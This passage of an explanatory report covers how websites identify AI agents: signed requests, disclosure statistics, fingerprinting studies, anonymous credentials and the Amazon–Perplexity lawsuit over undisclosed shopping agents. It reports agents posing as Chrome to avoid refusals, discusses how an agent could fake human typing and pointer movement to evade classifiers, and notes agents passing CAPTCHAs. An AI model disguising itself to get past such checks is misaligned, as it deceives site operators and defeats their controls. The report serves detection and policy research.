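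Which side is right depends partly on how many honest agents sign. Suppose that of 1,000 visits to the manufacturer's parts page, 600 come from people, 360 from honest agents and 40 from malicious agents that never sign.

| Unsigned visits | If 10% of honest agents sign | If 95% sign |
|---|---|---|
| From people | 600 | 600 |
| From honest agents | 324 | 18 |
| From malicious agents | 40 | 40 |
| Malicious share of all unsigned visits | 4% | 6% |
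| Malicious share of unsigned agents | 11% | 69% |

Even when nearly all honest agents sign their requests, an unsigned visitor is usually a person. A missing signature is a strong warning only if the site already knows the visitor is an agent.

A missing signature is a warning when the site knows that the sender usually signs its requests. If a bearing supplier's agent has signed every request to a manufacturer for six months, the manufacturer should be suspicious of an unsigned request in the supplier's name. This reasoning doesn't work for Google's or Meta's agents, which sign only some of their requests.

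Meunier and Major also let a site ask for a signature. The site refuses the request with an error code and a header that lists what to sign, and an agent that has a key can then sign the request and resend it. An ordinary browser has no key, so a person would see an error page. The method therefore suits an ordering system that only software uses, but not the public parts page.

### How many agents identify themselves

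The best available figure comes from Arkose Labs, which sells bot and agent detection. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026, 97.7% of the agent sessions Arkose classified as legitimate had no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose classified 77.4% of all agent sessions as legitimate, compared with 7.9% of sessions from known bots, so a site that blocked every undisclosed agent would turn away a lot of legitimate business.

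These percentages depend on Arkose Labs' own judgment, because it sorts visitors by behavior rather than identity. Its "self-disclosing" group includes agents whose operators publish their network addresses as well as those that sign, so the 2.3% is not the share that signs. Arkose benefits commercially if unidentified agents seem common, but its figures may also undercount them, because they leave out any agent that it mistook for a person, and few of those would have disclosed anything.

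Agents that give a name without proof may fare worse than those that give none. In October 2026, *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) tested 4,705 popular sites with page requests that differed only in the User-Agent line. About 21% of the sites refused a visitor calling itself ChatGPT-User but served the same visitor when it claimed to be Chrome. Only 5.7% refused an unknown research bot.

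The sites seem to refuse agents mainly because they lack proof of identity. The team took 180 pages that had refused its imitation of Anthropic's Claude-User and requested them through Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses published network addresses. The real fetcher retrieved 77% of the pages. It declined to fetch another 14%, mostly because of rules like those in robots.txt, and the sites blocked only 2%.

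Refusing agents that can't prove their identity gives their operators a reason to hide it. When a program that had been refused under agent names identified itself as Chrome instead, 61% of the refusals disappeared on a university network and 69% on a home connection.

### Recognizing agents from their traces

Site operators who want to limit unsigned agents first have to detect them. Several teams tried this in 2026 with fingerprinting, which identifies a visitor from the technical details and behavior it incidentally exposes.

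In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) at the University of Massachusetts Amherst tested whether a classifier could use four kinds of evidence to identify a website's visitors. They built a site and sent six agent systems to it 30 times each: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The agents did small tasks such as filling in a form or finding a hidden button. Thirty volunteers did the same tasks, and three traditional crawlers also visited the site.

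| Evidence | Example | Accuracy by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of requests | ChatGPT's agent worked in short bursts with long pauses | 85.7% |
| Settings of the encrypted connection | Browser Use and Skyvern listed encryption methods in a different order from the other four | 76.7% |
| Request headers | 89% of Browser Use's requests had combinations that no real browser sends | 82.0% |
| Behavior on the page | Skyvern filled in text without pressing any keys | 100% |

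All four together also reached 100%. The crawlers weren't part of the behavior and combined tests because they don't run the script that records behavior. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had nearly identical connections and headers, so only timing and behavior separated them reliably.

The perfect score came from a small and favorable test. The classifier trained on 29 visits by each agent and then had to recognize the 30th, on the same site with the same instructions. It also needed the whole visit to reach that score. After three requests, its F1 score was just over 60%. (F1 combines how often the classifier is right when it names an agent with how many of that agent's visits it finds.) A scraper collecting only one page would be gone before making three requests. Kang and colleagues suggest putting a non-sensitive page in front of the protected content to give the classifier more time.

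Wang and colleagues tested seven agents and 56 students on booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people's moved across the screen. People also typed more slowly and much less evenly. A classifier using only behavioral data had an F1 score above 0.99, but the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 when visitors did a task it hadn't trained on. Adding details of the browser and computer raised it to between 0.93 and 0.97.

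The team also turned on Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots. These fully blocked only Manus, which Cloudflare already lists as a verified bot. The other six agents finished their tasks.

In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) set up "honeysites", websites built to attract and record bots. They identified each visitor from its network address, connection settings and browser, without using its behavior. A classifier using all three was right 99.3% of the time. Agents running in the cloud were the easiest to recognize, and agents on a user's own computer were harder because they shared its address and often its browser.

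| | Kang and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Fayolle and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| People | 30 volunteers on the researchers' laptop | 56 students on their own computers | The researchers, on two computers |
| Best result | 100% accuracy | F1 of 1.00 | 99.3% accuracy |
| Result with less evidence | F1 just over 0.60 after three requests | F1 of 0.63 from behavior on an unfamiliar task | 45% accuracy from connection settings alone |
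| What an imitator would have to fake | Timing, connection, headers and behavior | Browser details and behavior | Network address, connection and browser details |

Small changes in a product can also change its traces. ChatGPT's agent pasted text in Wang and colleagues' test but typed it character by character in the test by Kang and colleagues. A site would have to keep retraining its classifier as operators updated their agents.

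### Agents that imitate people

None of the three teams tested an agent built to copy human behavior closely. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their method couldn't identify a perfect imitation. They expect imitation to take a lot of work, though, because an agent that faked only some of the evidence would leave contradictions, and because changing the connection settings means modifying the browser's encryption software.

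Clumsy disguises seem to backfire. Fayolle and colleagues found that the "stealth" modes of two agents often made them easier to detect. For example, one reported a notification setting that doesn't exist in any standard browser.

The argument about the effort of disguising an agent is weaker for one that runs inside a person's own browser. Its connection settings are already those of a real person's browser, so it would mainly need to fake uneven typing and curved pointer movements. That would remove much of the evidence that Wang and colleagues' method uses. Fayolle and colleagues' classifier ignores behavior, so better typing wouldn't affect it, but it would have to rely on small differences in the browser. It found enough of them on two Linux computers, but that is little evidence that it would do so across millions of different machines.

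CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop bots, don't reliably stop AI agents. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, both using the Sonnet 4.5 model, got past every defense on the honeysites, including the CAPTCHAs.

Fingerprinting works best on agents that aren't trying hard to hide, and many of those are honest. It can also mistake people for agents. If a shop has 100,000 human visitors a day and its classifier wrongly flags 1% of them, it will flag 1,000 people a day. A shop could reasonably slow down a flagged visitor or ask for a login, but refusing service on this evidence alone would be too harsh.

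### Objections to compulsory identification

If every site required identification, the companies that decide which identities to accept would gain a lot of power, and they already have a good deal. Cloudflare and Akamai handle traffic for 49% of the sites that Chen and colleagues measured but account for 75% of the refusals. The rules are hard to see from outside, since 88% of the refusals of agents fetching pages for users came from sites whose robots.txt didn't forbid them.

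Supporters of signing can reply that Web Bot Auth is open to any operator and has no central list. But a site that lets Cloudflare decide which agents to block still depends on Cloudflare's rules. Networks that block agents for their customers could at least publish their rules and offer a way to appeal.

Small developers have a related complaint that a large AI company can prove its identity with its own network addresses, while someone who builds an agent from open-source parts usually can't. Chen and colleagues see signed requests as the remedy, because an operator can sign without owning network addresses. But their test showed only that sites admit a famous company's verified fetcher, and sites might still refuse a verified agent they don't recognize. Signing wouldn't help Northfield's agent if the manufacturer's network provider accepts only well-known names.

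The third objection is that identification makes people easier to track. When thousands of customers share one assistant, its signature reveals little about any of them. But an agent run from a personal web address reveals that address to every site it visits. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals and recommend replacing keys, but a new key doesn't help if the web address stays the same. They accept that signing reduces anonymity and write that the protocol is the wrong choice for an agent meant to remain unidentified.

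Leaving agents unidentified also reduces people's privacy, because sites then have to examine every visitor more closely. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people in which a user lost 78% to 85% of their anonymity within 60 seconds of starting to browse. A site that fingerprints all its visitors to find the agents collects the same kind of data about its human customers.

### Anonymous credentials

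An anonymous credential lets a visitor prove one fact, such as having an account in good standing, without revealing who it is. Meunier and Major leave anonymous authentication out of their protocol, but Fayolle and colleagues expect future defenses to make more use of such signals, and name Private Access Tokens as an example. Many designs use blind signatures, the technique Friedman and Resnick proposed for giving each person a single pseudonym. For a customer's shopping agent, one could work like this:

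1. The agent creates a random number and disguises it mathematically.
2. An issuer, such as the company that made the customer's phone, checks the device or account and signs the disguised number.
3. The agent removes the disguise. The signature remains valid, but the issuer has never seen the number underneath.
4. The agent gives the number and the signature to a shop, which checks them with the issuer's public key.
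5. The shop records the number so that nobody can use it again.

Even if the shop and the issuer compared records, they couldn't tell from the token which customer it came from. The issuer could give each customer 100 tokens a day, which would limit a scraper without identifying anyone. The customer's network address or browser could still identify them, so the token protects privacy only if the shop doesn't fingerprint its visitors.

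These tokens address the objection about tracking better than the one about power, because somebody still has to choose the issuers. A small developer whose device or account no issuer accepts would be shut out again. A shop would also have no history to judge and nobody to contact when something goes wrong. The tokens seem well suited to limiting how many pages a visitor reads, but a manufacturer accepting a large order needs to know who placed it.

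### Amazon and Perplexity

The largest legal dispute over disclosure so far concerns Comet, a Perplexity browser whose AI assistant can shop for its user. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026), Amazon argued that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, by not disclosing when the assistant was shopping. Perplexity replied that applying the law this way would be an "alarming expansion" of it.

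In March 2026, Amazon initially won a federal district court order requiring Perplexity to keep its AI shopping assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case continued. The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* reports that the court found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorization.

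On August 4, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out that order. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the customer's computer and loads Amazon's pages from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and gets instructions back, but those servers never contact Amazon's. The judges concluded that the customer is the one accessing Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason.

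Civil liberties groups, including the ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*), had urged the court to reject Amazon's reading of the law. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10. The August ruling therefore stands, and the lawsuit returns to the district court.

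The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggest. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win its hacking claims, not that agents may conceal what they are. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that they were answering a new legal question on the facts in front of them. Rijo notes that Amazon can still set rules in its site's terms of service, which could include a duty for agents to disclose what they are. The reasoning also may not cover agents such as Meta's Muse, which shop from their operator's own servers.

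### Setting rules by the type of request

The manufacturer can avoid much of this dispute by asking for identification only when a request could do harm. Anyone could read the parts page without signing requests, up to a page limit for each network address. A person or agent would have to sign requests or log in to an account to bid on an order.

With these rules, the manufacturer rarely has to guess whether a visitor is human. Fingerprinting would help mainly with heavy traffic on the public pages, where a wrong guess briefly delays a customer. Northfield's agent could start reading without approval, and Northfield would have a reason to set up signing once it wanted to bid.
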